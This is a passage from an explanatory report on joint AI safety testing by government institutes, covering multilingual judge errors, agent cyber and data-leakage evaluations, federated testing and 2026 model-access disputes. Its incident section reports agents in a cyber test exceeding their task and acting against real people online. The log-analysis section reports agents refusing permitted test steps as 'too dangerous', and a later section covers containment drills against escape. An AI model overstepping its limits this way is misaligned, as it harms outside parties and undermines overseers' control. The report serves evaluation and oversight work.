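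The models also often answered in a different language from the prompt. In the first exercise, one model answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and 42% in Mandarin. One model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The scores for these languages therefore measure how safely the models respond to prompts in Cantonese or Telugu, but they are little evidence of how safely the models write in either language.

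Testing agents added the problem of translating code. The teams had to decide whether to translate tool names, the data inside the tools and the instructions describing them. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool's database, the agent couldn't find the person. Although the Telugu team wrote names in Telugu script in both places, the agents sometimes converted them back into English letters, and the search failed. On the leakage tasks, about 14% of Model A's attempts in Telugu ended in a technical failure, compared with 1.3% in English.

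Such failures can make an agent look less safe or more safe. An agent that can't work its tools fails harmless tasks, but it may pass a task with a hidden harmful instruction because it can't carry the instruction out. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Farsi team attributed this to incompetence, because the agents also failed more often to operate the tools in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves, so a government that took the higher score as a sign of strong safeguards would be unprepared for the next model.

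Differences in law can make a test item invalid. One prompt in the first exercise treated copying T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land" as a copyright violation. Canada's institute marked the Cantonese answers, and in Canada the copyright on Eliot's work expired at the start of 2016, 50 years after the end of the year he died. A model that helped a Canadian user copy the poem would do nothing wrong. The Cantonese test also mixed two settings, because the translators wrote the prompts for Hong Kong while the annotator judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada.

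Another weakness was the small number of annotators. In the first exercise, one person marked all the Farsi answers and another marked all the Telugu ones. The Korean team had four reviewers, who often disagreed, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. Nobody would have noticed either problem with only one annotator.

Annotators in different countries may also have understood the rules differently. In the agent exercise, 13 fraud tasks contained hidden instructions, and Model A passed all 13 in Kiswahili, 4 in English and 1 in Mandarin. The agent may have behaved that differently, but the teams may also have disagreed about what counts as resisting an instruction. To find out, every team could mark the same 50 English records before starting on its own language. In a more limited check, Australia, Japan and Korea reviewed Singapore's marks for the English tasks.

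### What native speakers caught

The automated scores for the multilingual exercise at first looked broadly similar across languages. Human reviewers then found errors in the scores for several languages, especially Telugu and Farsi, according to the first account from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Without these reviewers, Singapore could have published the similarity as a finding.

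Recognising some of the errors required knowing how people speak. Farsi speakers often consider a blunt refusal impolite, so the models tended to give an explanation first and refuse in the middle of the answer. The judge detected refusals only at the beginning. In Kiswahili, it even missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi", meaning "Sorry, I can't".

Others depended on local knowledge. When asked in Farsi for secret defence information, a model refused but then suggested sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, such as Telegram. The judge accepted this answer. It also accepted an English story about a man called Caleb who defends his town with illegal ammunition, but rejected essentially the same story in Farsi, in which the hero had an Afghan name.

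The most practical finding depended on both Kenyan knowledge of fraud and Canadian knowledge of Telugu. One of Kenya's tasks was to pose as a phone company's customer service and send a customer a fake link for updating an M-Pesa PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. A central team writing its own tasks might never have thought of this fraud, and would have recorded two refusals if it had tested only in English.

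A central team could have found some of the other errors by reading machine translations, since a warning followed by harmful instructions is usually still clear in translation. Native speakers help most where meaning depends on manners, names or law. But in these exercises, they sometimes had to apply rules they thought were wrong. The Cantonese annotator followed the guide and accepted an answer that explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because the answer included a warning, but recorded an objection.

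### Judge models since the exercises

Later research suggests multilingual judges are still unreliable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed a large archive of language-technology papers and found 650 that mentioned judge models. Only 33 of these used the models to evaluate text in several languages or in languages with little training data. Most of the 33 relied on a single judge, and in many of them the researchers trusted its verdicts too readily.

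Adding more judges may not help much. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), individual judges were fairly consistent with themselves but often disagreed with one another. They agreed most about visible features such as refusals and least about cultural sensitivity.

Studies that compare judges with humans seem to conflict. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports average agreement above 92% across ten languages, on 1,280 answers. *IndicSafe* (2026) used 18 bilingual annotators to check 3,000 answers, mostly from a test in South Asian languages, and reports an agreement of only about 0.64. But this second figure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

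kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The Japanese counts from 2025 show that both results can describe the same judge. Observed agreement was 92.6%, and chance alone would have produced 81.4%, so kappa was 0.60, but the judge missed more than half of the harmful answers. Neither agreement nor kappa can therefore establish that a judge is fit for safety testing. Evaluators also need to publish the share of harmful answers that the judge missed in each language.

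Singapore and South Korea have since changed the design to address several weaknesses in the agent exercise. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 everyday office, customer service and personal tasks that both institutes ran. For each task, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria that were as factual as possible. For example, the judge checks whether an email contained an API key, a code that gives access to a software service, rather than whether it disclosed "sensitive information".

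They also score correctness and safety separately, so an agent can't earn a good result by refusing to work. If an agent never reaches the step where it could leak something, the criterion counts as NA. The institutes leave these cases out of the safety score but report how often they occur, which prevents the confusion over Model B's Korean results.

Each institute built its own test environment, so South Korea no longer depended on Singapore to run the agents. The two environments differ in several ways, including how the agent talks to the simulated user, so the institutes will struggle to explain any difference in their scores. But when an agent leaks the same data in both environments, the cause is much more likely to be the agent than one institute's software.

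## Testing the cyber skills of AI agents at several sites

In the cyber part of the July 2025 exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office each ran agents themselves. They started from a common set-up, and each then varied different settings to see which ones changed an agent's score. Singapore ran the agents for the fraud and leakage part, so that part provides little evidence about how scores depend on who runs a test.

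### The set-up

The institutes tested two open-weight models, which they called E and F, on "capture the flag" puzzles. To solve one, an agent has to find a hidden string of text, the flag, by cracking a code, searching a file or breaking into a program. Cybench has 40 puzzles of professional difficulty, and Intercode has 79 that turned out to be much easier. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so the institutes didn't need judge models, translators or annotators to score the answers.

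All three institutes used Inspect and a version of Cybench that the American institute had prepared. In the baseline, each agent attempted every task ten times and had tools for running operating system commands (Bash) and Python programs. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Baseline | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.55, 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 |
| Token limit per attempt | 2.5 million | 5 million |
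| Prompt | Standard | Extra reasoning instructions; step-by-step reasoning with an example |
| Tools | Bash and Python | No Bash tools; no Python tool |

The prompt tests were an exception. They used a temperature of 1.0, so the institutes compared them with a separate baseline at that temperature.

Kenya, Canada and South Korea joined for the analysis, which the institutes divided by topic. Australia drew on five research organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and a university institute, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

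### A statistical model for nested results

Ten attempts at each of 79 tasks produce 790 results, but the results are not independent, because an agent that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it the tenth time too. For a success rate of 56.5%, the formula that assumes independence gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If half of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the standard error for performance on similar tasks is 4.1 points.

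The institutes used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the British institute, to deal with this. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) treats results as nested, with attempts grouped into tasks and tasks into benchmarks. A hierarchical model estimates all these levels together, so results on one task inform the estimates for similar ones.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of attempts across a benchmark, and the variation in success rates between tasks suggests giving that average the weight of ten attempts. The agent then tries a new task twice and succeeds both times. Its raw score is 100%, but the hierarchical estimate is (6 + 2)/(10 + 2), or 67%. With 100 successes in 100 attempts, the estimate would be (6 + 100)/(10 + 100), or 96%. This method, called partial pooling, keeps a few lucky attempts from counting for too much.

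The framework is also Bayesian. The analyst states a range of plausible values in advance, and the data narrow it to a credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability if the model and starting range are right. The institutes tried several statistical models and chose the one that fitted best. In simplified form, it was:

log-odds of success = task within its benchmark + AI model + temperature + token limit + prompt + tools + (AI model × temperature)

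The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The product at the end allows temperature to affect E and F differently. The estimates for E and F also influenced each other, although two AI models provide little evidence of how much such models usually differ.

This extra work can be worthwhile when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four statistical methods and found that those ignoring the nesting gave biased estimates. Such estimates can make two equivalent models look different. On a test of agents, the hierarchical method's estimates of how much reasoning effort helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those of a common alternative.

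### Which settings changed the scores

The choice of benchmark affected success rates most. In the baseline runs at temperature 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their credible intervals overlapped slightly. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing one kind of tool.

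The tool test was weak because the agents could easily get round it. When either the Python or the Bash tool was removed, they ran its commands through the other. But this took far more computing. On Intercode, removing the Python tool multiplied E's token use by about 13 and F's by about 120. An institute that looked only at success rates would miss this increase.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million hardly raised E's success rate on Cybench, even though E had reached the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts. E often repeated itself, with some consecutive reasoning steps almost identical in 55.3% of its attempts. F was more likely to give up, which it did in about 40% of its failed baseline runs. The institutes estimated the effect of lower limits by counting only the successes that had used fewer tokens. Both agents gained little from limits above 1 million tokens. This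 method needs no new runs, but it assumes that an agent would behave the same way under a tighter limit.

Running more than five attempts per task also added little precision. If half the variance comes from differences between tasks, the standard error on Intercode is 4.3 points with five attempts and 4.1 with ten, so an institute would do better to spend the money on more tasks. One attempt is still too few to judge an individual task, because E had both successes and failures on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and F on 45.

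The finding about prompts is less certain than it sounds. On Intercode, both alternative prompts lowered both models' scores, and F's fell from 56.5% to 50.8% with one. If repeated attempts are independent, the standard error of that difference on these 79 tasks is at most 2.5 points, so the drop is at least 2.3 standard errors. E's score fell by almost as much with the other prompt. These are the largest of several differences, so chance may have exaggerated them. But the chosen statistical model pooled the effect of prompts across both benchmarks, which could hide an effect confined to Intercode.

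Most of the design changes in this exercise had no clear effect. The European Commission's public announcement, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), gave a different impression by stressing that "small changes in evaluation design can significantly impact results", which is true of many tests.

### A contradiction about temperature

Temperature was the only setting with a significant effect, but Seah and colleagues contradict themselves about which model it affected. They report in the results that model E's success rate fell at high temperatures while model F's barely changed, but in the summary of key findings that F's accuracy fell while E was "largely unaffected".

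The results are almost certainly right, because separate analyses agree with them. When the temperature on Intercode rose from 0.55 to 1.15, E tried about 142% more distinct tool commands, but its average score fell by about 39%. The models' other sampling settings probably explain this. F was limited to the 64 most probable next tokens, with the least likely of those cut off, while E had no such limits, so a higher temperature gave E many more unlikely tokens to choose from. The test therefore did not compare the two models' sensitivity to temperature under equal conditions.

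The mistake matters because the summary uses it to support advice on tuning each model before a test. Readers who follow that advice would worry about temperature for the wrong model. Several institutes wrote parts of the analysis, and nobody seems to have checked the summary against those parts. The caption of the chart on hallucinations supports this, because it describes an agent that "gives up or stops progressing", a description that belongs to the previous chart. A network could catch such errors by asking someone who did not write the summary to trace every claim in it to a result.

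### Faults in the test environment

Some attempts failed because of the computer environment the institutes had built, or because of mistakes in the tasks. Both agents failed Intercode's Task 7 all ten times. The transcripts showed an agent failing to download a file because its virtual machine could not find the web address, although a person with an ordinary browser could open the file. The instructions for Task 79 called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

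To see how common such problems were, the institutes searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found signs of a fault in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's. The agents might have failed some of these anyway, and a stronger agent might have found another way to solve the tasks.

These faults could still have changed the comparison between the models. Applying those shares to the Intercode scores at temperature 1.0 gives a rough upper limit on the effect. If every affected attempt had succeeded, E would have risen from 67.5% to about 72% and F from 56.5% to about 74%, erasing E's 11-point lead. The true effect is probably much smaller, but the success rates alone can't rule out one this large.

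Seah and colleagues suggest that institutes consider excluding tasks on which agents repeatedly run into faults and fail. An institute that does this should remove the whole task for every model. Removing only the failed attempts would raise the score of whichever model ran into more faults, because its successes on the same tasks would still count.

The keyword search was also crude. "Timeout" can appear because a server is broken or because the agent wrote a slow program. The error message in Task 79, "No such file or directory", contains none of the phrases the institutes listed. A separate scan by an AI model found that agents tried to open a missing, corrupted or wrongly formatted file in about half of the Intercode runs, though not every such error ruins an attempt.

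### A common method for reading logs

Researchers from the British and American institutes, the evaluation group METR and four other organisations have since proposed a more careful method. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to state their purpose, organise the logs in a database and read some by hand before automating anything. They then turn the purpose into a precise question, build a scanner to search for the answer, check the scanner against human labels and analyse the results statistically.

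The worked example uses Cybench with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, as in the 2025 baseline. The scores were unexpectedly low. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" caught only a few of these cases, because different models refuse in different words.

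The researchers therefore used an AI model as a scanner to sort each transcript into one of four categories, from an earnest attempt to persistent refusal. In early trials the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of sorting the transcript, so they clarified its instructions. They also recommend that people check a sample of transcripts in which the scanner found nothing.

The cause of a failure can matter more to a government than the score. An agent that refuses to hack may become dangerous if someone removes its safeguards, and one stopped by a broken download may succeed on a better machine.

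### Separating institutes from settings

The cyber exercise can show how settings affect scores, but not how the institute running the tests affects them. Each institute varied different settings, and the chosen statistical model had no term for the institute. If one institute's machines lowered every score, the analysis could have attributed the drop to the settings that institute was testing.

An invented example with two institutes shows the problem:

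| | Baseline | No Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| Institute 1 | 60% | 58% |
| Institute 2 | 54% | 52% |

If Institute 1 runs only the baseline and Institute 2 runs only the test without Python, removing Python seems to lower the score by 8 points. If both institutes run both tests, an analyst can see that removing Python lowers the score by 2 points and that the institutes differ by 6. This is a crossed design, in which every institute tests every setting. It also lets the analyst check whether a setting matters more at one site than another. If Institute 2 had scored 40% without Python, its score would have dropped by 14 points instead of 2.

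The institutes ran the baseline partly to check that their set-ups were consistent, but Seah and colleagues did not publish baseline scores for each institute. If all three ran it in full, they already have the data for a direct comparison. Knowing which institute ran which model would also help, because F's higher rate of environment faults could come from F's approach or from the machines it ran on.

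A partly crossed design, with all three institutes running the baseline, would have needed only a fifth more attempts. The exercise had ten settings, including the baseline. Testing both models on all 119 tasks, with ten attempts each, takes 2,380 attempts per setting, or 23,800 in total. If one institute runs the baseline, having the other two repeat it adds 4,760 attempts. A fully crossed design, with every institute running every setting, would take 71,400 attempts, or 35,700 with five attempts per task. Even a fully crossed design would give only a rough estimate of how much institutes differ in general, because it would include only three.

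### The same scenarios in Singapore and South Korea

The work on data leaks by Singapore and South Korea comes closest to a crossed test of agents. Each institute ran every scenario ten times with every agent in its own environment. The first round had 11 scenarios, so each institute ran each agent 110 times. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the three agents completed 43, 15 and 2 runs fully correctly and safely in Singapore, but 9, 3 and 0 in South Korea. The agents ranked in the same order at both institutes, but the two sets of results would have led a government to very different conclusions about how far to trust the best agent.

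The institutes then refined the test and ran 12 scenarios, six written by each side. The results in Baek and colleagues were much closer. Out of 60 runs per agent on each set, these were fully correct and safe:

| Scenarios | Agent | Singapore's runs | South Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Written by Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Written by Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
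| Written by South Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Written by South Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Written by South Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

Five of the six pairs differ by at most two runs. The exception is Agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is about 2.6 standard errors. B handled the data safely in nearly all of those runs at both institutes, so the gap came from how often it completed the task correctly.

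Baek and colleagues are less favourable, stressing that scores still varied and that results are hard to reproduce with separately built software. Their other measures support this. On South Korea's scenarios, Agent C met 89.7% of the correctness criteria in Singapore and 74.2% in South Korea. Different rules for stopping a run may explain part of this gap. Singapore left out eight of C's runs because they reached its step limit, while no run reached South Korea's limit. The table above counts those eight as failures.

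The improvement since the first round is encouraging, but its cause is unclear because the institutes also changed the agents and some of the scenarios. Some of the agreement may come from shared mistakes, since both institutes used the same judge model. When people checked a tenth of the first-round runs, they disagreed with that round's judge on 18% of the safety criteria at both institutes.

The second report also has errors in its safety scores. It gives Agent A 80.0% in Singapore's runs of its own scenarios, but the counts beside that figure are 242 out of 284, which is 85.2%. On South Korea's scenarios, Singapore appears to have left the "NA" cases in the total, although the agreed rule was to exclude them. Under that rule, A's score would be 89.6% instead of 86.9%. Readers can correct both figures only because the institutes published their counts.

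This design shows how far two institutes' results differ, but not which part of their set-ups is responsible, which is the opposite weakness to the cyber exercise. The institutes could learn more if each also ran the other's environment software. If the scores varied with the software, the cause would be in the environment, and if they varied with the institute running it, the cause would be in the local machines, model access or staff.

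### Agents and tests since 2025

The scores from the cyber exercise are now a poor measure of what agents can do. Both models failed about nine in ten attempts on Cybench. By July 2026, the British and American institutes were testing whether models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies. The following month, METR's president discussed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026).

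The exercise's advice to check that every task is possible still makes sense for any agent. Its finding that extra tokens stop helping before 1 million does not carry over, because a stronger agent may benefit from tokens that did not help E. Seah and colleagues recommend using a comparable model to find this cutoff again before each test.

The Network does not seem to have held a fourth joint exercise. UK AISI's account of the July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions none. Models E and F have open weights, so the three institutes could still run the missing parts of a crossed design on them. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the institutes did not publish the models' names.

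## Sharing data, models and results

To check a result in full, a second institute needs to know which model was tested. It also needs the test items, the code, the logs, access to the same model, and the first institute's findings. Institutes have reasons, some of them good, for withholding each of these.

### What a second institute needs

In the invented fraud test, a second institute that received only the refusal rate of 92% could not check it. If the institute also had the logs, it could read the responses counted as refusals and find the ones in which the model had helped. With the items, the code and access to the model, it could rerun the whole test and see whether the model still behaved the same way.

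Test questions are hard to share because publishing them can inflate later scores. Suppose a model can answer 60% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised the answers to 40 of a test's 200 questions because they leaked into its training data. It will score 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%, or 68%, and the extra 8 points will look like progress. Institutes therefore keep some questions secret. But a closed model usually runs on its developer's servers, so an institute that tests one has to send the developer its questions and trust the company not to keep them or train on them.

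Some test items are also dangerous to share. A question about growing a pathogen reveals little, but the answer key may amount to instructions. The key therefore needs more protection than the questions, although nobody can check the marking without it.

Code is easier to share. A program that marks multiple-choice answers is harmless, and Inspect and Moonshot are already free. The main exception is an agent's scaffold. If a team has spent months making a model better at breaking into computers, the scaffold it used is a hacking tool, whatever the team built it for.

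Logs combine all these problems. They contain the questions, the model's answers (including any harmful ones) and sometimes reasoning that the developer treats as a trade secret. Institutes can still get much of the benefit from a stripped-down log. If two of them hold the same 1,319 arithmetic questions, each needs to send only a list of question numbers, with a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. Such lists would have allowed the paired comparison of the British and American GSM8K scores, which can't be done from the published totals. They would not expose a mistake like the one in the fraud test, which can be noticed only by reading the answers.

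Findings can also be dangerous to share. If an institute discovers a way past a model's safeguards, publishing the method helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem. Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw first and publish after an agreed delay. Evaluators can do the same with a closed model, but a delay helps less with an open-weight model because nobody can repair the copies already downloaded. A government may also classify a finding that reveals a weakness in its own defences.

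### Sending the code to the data

Medical researchers face a similar problem, because hospitals often can't release patient records. One solution is to leave the records at each hospital and send the analysis there. OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international collaboration coordinated from Columbia University, has worked this way since 2014.

Each OHDSI partner first converts its records to a common data model called OMOP. This puts diagnoses, prescriptions and visits in the same tables everywhere and replaces local codes with standard ones, so that a heart attack has the same code in Seoul as in New York. The partner then runs automatic checks for errors, such as a drug record dated before the patient's birth. The leaders of a study write a protocol and a program that carries it out. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall, inspects the output,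 hides any counts small enough to identify a patient and returns only summary results, which the study leaders combine.

The method works on a large scale. *Characterizing treatment pathways at scale using the OHDSI network* (Hripcsak, Ryan and colleagues, 2016) compared the treatment of three diseases using 11 data sources from four countries, with records on 250 million patients. Almost a quarter of the patients with high blood pressure had received a sequence of drugs that no other patient in the study had. Suchard, Schuemie and colleagues (2019, *The Lancet*) later compared first treatments for high blood pressure using nine databases covering 4.9 million patients. Most comparisons between types of drug showed no difference in effectiveness, but patients who started on thiazide-type diuretics had about 16% fewer heart attacks than those who started on ACE inhibitors, the more common choice.

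The researchers also tested their method with negative controls, which are outcomes the drugs should not affect. No blood pressure drug should change the risk of an ingrown toenail, for example, so an analysis that finds such an effect is biased. They used the size of these false effects to correct their other estimates. An AI network could test and correct its grading in much the same way by hiding prepared answers with known marks among the real ones at every site.

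Sending a program works better than sending instructions. In *Reproducible variability*, Ostropolets, Albogami and colleagues (2023) gave nine teams a published study's written description of a group of patients and asked them to select that group from the same database. The correct group had 6,196 patients, but the teams' groups ranged from 2,159 to 63,619. On average, a team interpreted only four of the ten selection criteria as intended. The study of 146 economics teams found the same weakness in written specifications.

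MedPerf is a closer match for AI evaluation than OHDSI, which analyses patient records. It is a platform for testing medical AI models inside hospitals, from MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*. A committee chooses a medical task and supplies one program that prepares the data and another that calculates the scores. Each hospital runs the first program on its own scans and registers the resulting dataset with a checksum, which would reveal any later change. The developers package their models in containers, bundles of software that should run the same way on any machine. The hospital downloads a model and runs it on site, so the scans never leave the hospital. The hospital then calculates the scores and decides whether to release them.

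The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge used this method to test 41 models at 32 institutions on six continents. Each model had to outline brain tumours on MRI scans, and the organisers compared its outlines with those of human experts, using a measure called the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (size of the model's outline + size of the expert's outline)

If the expert marks 1,000 points on a scan, the model marks 900, and 800 of these coincide, the score is 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) found that the models generally worked well at new hospitals but failed badly on some data. An average can hide such failures. A model that scores 0.90 at 31 hospitals and 0.40 at the 32nd still averages 0.88. A test on data from one or two famous hospitals might have missed the problem.

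Faults are harder to investigate because the organisers can't open the scans. When a model fails at one site, they have to ask the hospital whether the model, the scanner or the expert's outline was the cause, so the hospital needs someone with the time and skill to check.

### Which safety tests could work this way

The method suits AI safety tests in which the sensitive material already belongs to one site and a program or local staff can score the results there. It also suits tests of a closed model that a company won't release. The model, like the hospital's records, stays where it is, so the test must be sent to the company.

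| Test | What stays | What travels | What the host must be trusted to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of fraud requests based on real police cases | The requests | An open-weight model and the scoring program | Use every request and mark the answers by the agreed rules |
| Medical advice in reply to real patients' questions | The questions and records | An open-weight model and the scoring program | Remove names from anything it releases |
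| Knowledge of dangerous biology | The questions and answer key | An open-weight model | Keep the key secret and report every result |
| Any automated test of a closed model | The model | The questions and code | Run the real model and delete the questions |

The last row requires the most trust, because the host is the company whose product is under test. It could run a more cautious version of the model than customers get, or study the test questions. Special processors can reduce the problem by signing a record of which program they ran. An institute can use this record to confirm that the company ran the agreed test on a model file with the agreed checksum. The record can't show that customers receive the same model or that a hospital's or police force's data are genuine.

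A dishonest or careless host could also leave out awkward cases or run the test several times and report the result it preferred. A network can make this harder by having hosts register their datasets in advance, as MedPerf does, and by requiring them to report every run. Summary results can leak information. If a host reports 60 harmful answers out of 200, removes one confidential case and then reports 59 out of 199, anyone who sees both reports can tell that the model's answer to that case was harmful.

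Tests of agents that hack are a poor fit for federated evaluation. The organisers often have to read the transcripts to find out whether the agent or the test environment failed, and an agent with dangerous skills can harm the host or other people.

### The 2026 dispute over access

None of these arrangements helps an institute that can't get the model at all. In September 2026, this happened to the British institute, which had until then tested many leading models before release.

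For months, the US government had been tightening its control over who could use new models. By July, the White House was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic then gave a group of US organisations access to its Mythos 5.1 model, but not the British institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), published on 9 September, noted that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests.

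On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, described this as the institute's second setback of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models, and that the developers were "American companies". The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, so the evidence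 for the request comes from officials' statements to journalists, not a published order.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, added that Donald Trump's representatives and the two companies had not immediately responded to requests for comment. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) provided firmer evidence, confirming that the institute was evaluating the latest models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government", though this wording does not specify the terms.

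By December, the institute was testing leading models again. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had both beaten its most difficult simulated network. But access still depends on the companies' goodwill and, in practice, on the US government's. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take access for granted. Their figure of 17 days for the interruption may be too low. It matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's, but Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least 15 days before Politico's report, so the institute may have waited a month or more for that model.

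Such a delay also makes results less comparable, since a closed model may change between one institute's test and the next. A joint exercise needs every member to have access in the same few days, and one government can prevent that. Stan reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That rule would also exclude foreign staff who came to work at an American institute. An institute without access can still test open-weight models. According to AISI, the British institute, these perform on cyber tests like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

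### The August 2026 incident

An institute that gets a powerful model has to keep it under control during the test. On 28 July 2026, the British institute noticed unusual data transfers from its systems. It investigated and found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test, AI agents had gone beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The actions caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

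The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure what the models could do with an attacker's tools. It had not told them to avoid the open internet, and its monitoring was not designed to follow the test in real time. The tasks were also nearly impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards unusual methods.

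The choice of model mattered a great deal. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs (21%) with the company's model Mythos 5 were affected. If those 43 were among the 122, only one of the other 79 runs was affected, or about 1%. A set-up that seems safe after dozens of runs with one model may therefore be unsafe with another.

The institute published a report on 4 August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It promised three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its evaluations.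 Evaluators used to have internet access by default but now have to justify it for each test.

The investigation also shows why sharing logs is useful. On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the agents had behaved in this way, so readers can compare the two. Anthropic examined the transcripts of all nine Mythos 5 runs. It had an interest in how its model appeared, which is a good reason to want the institute's analysis as well, but the company also knows things about the model that an outside tester doesn't.

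### Sending dangerous tests to smaller sites

According to Bloomberg, the British institute is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. If it needed about two months and the help of a national cyber agency to make its tests safer, a new institute with a handful of engineers should not begin with the same tests.

A small site could not count on avoiding unsanctioned actions by doing only a few runs. If each run had the same 8% chance of an unsanctioned action as in the British test, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one in ten runs would be 1 − (112/122)¹⁰, or about 57%. This estimate is rough because some agents in the British test used accounts and files that others had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, and because the rate depends heavily on the model and on whether it has internet access.

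A safer arrangement is for a well-equipped institute to run the agents in a secured environment while staff at smaller sites write tasks, watch the runs and read the transcripts remotely. These staff would learn much of the work, but not how to build and defend the environment. Another option is to send out only tests with simulated tools and no internet connection, like the data leakage scenarios that Singapore and South Korea each ran for themselves. These tests measure different risks, so they can't replace the most dangerous cyber tests.

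If a smaller site wants to run dangerous tests, the network could first send it a drill, a harmless program that tries to reach an outside address, copy a file and continue after a stop order. Blocking all three attempts and reporting them within minutes would be better evidence of the site's security than answers to a questionnaire. The drill would have to change regularly, because a capable agent will try things that the last drill did not, and AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

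### Agreements between two countries

Two governments can exchange some material that a ten-member network can't. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes that began in May 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will regularly exchange information about leading models' capabilities, new risks and evaluation methods, and will work on compatible standards. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

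These channels are the agreement's main advantage over the Network. Britain and Canada already have rules for handling each other's secrets, so they don't need to negotiate what Canadian colleagues may read. Only four of the Network's ten members belong to Five Eyes, and the other six could not simply use these channels.

The agreement is less definite about testing. The two governments will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, with no date, budget or list of models. Even if they test together, their two institutes can show that their results differ but not which result is wrong. In the 2024 pilot, a third score made Singapore's first result look suspicious. Britain and Canada also can't give each other an American company's model without the company's permission.

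Connecting many institutes through separate agreements would be slow, since ten members would need 45, one for each pair. The British government has also made a wider offer. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham announced that he was opening up the institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. He did not say whether this would include its secret tests, its logs or access to models.

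### How much to publish

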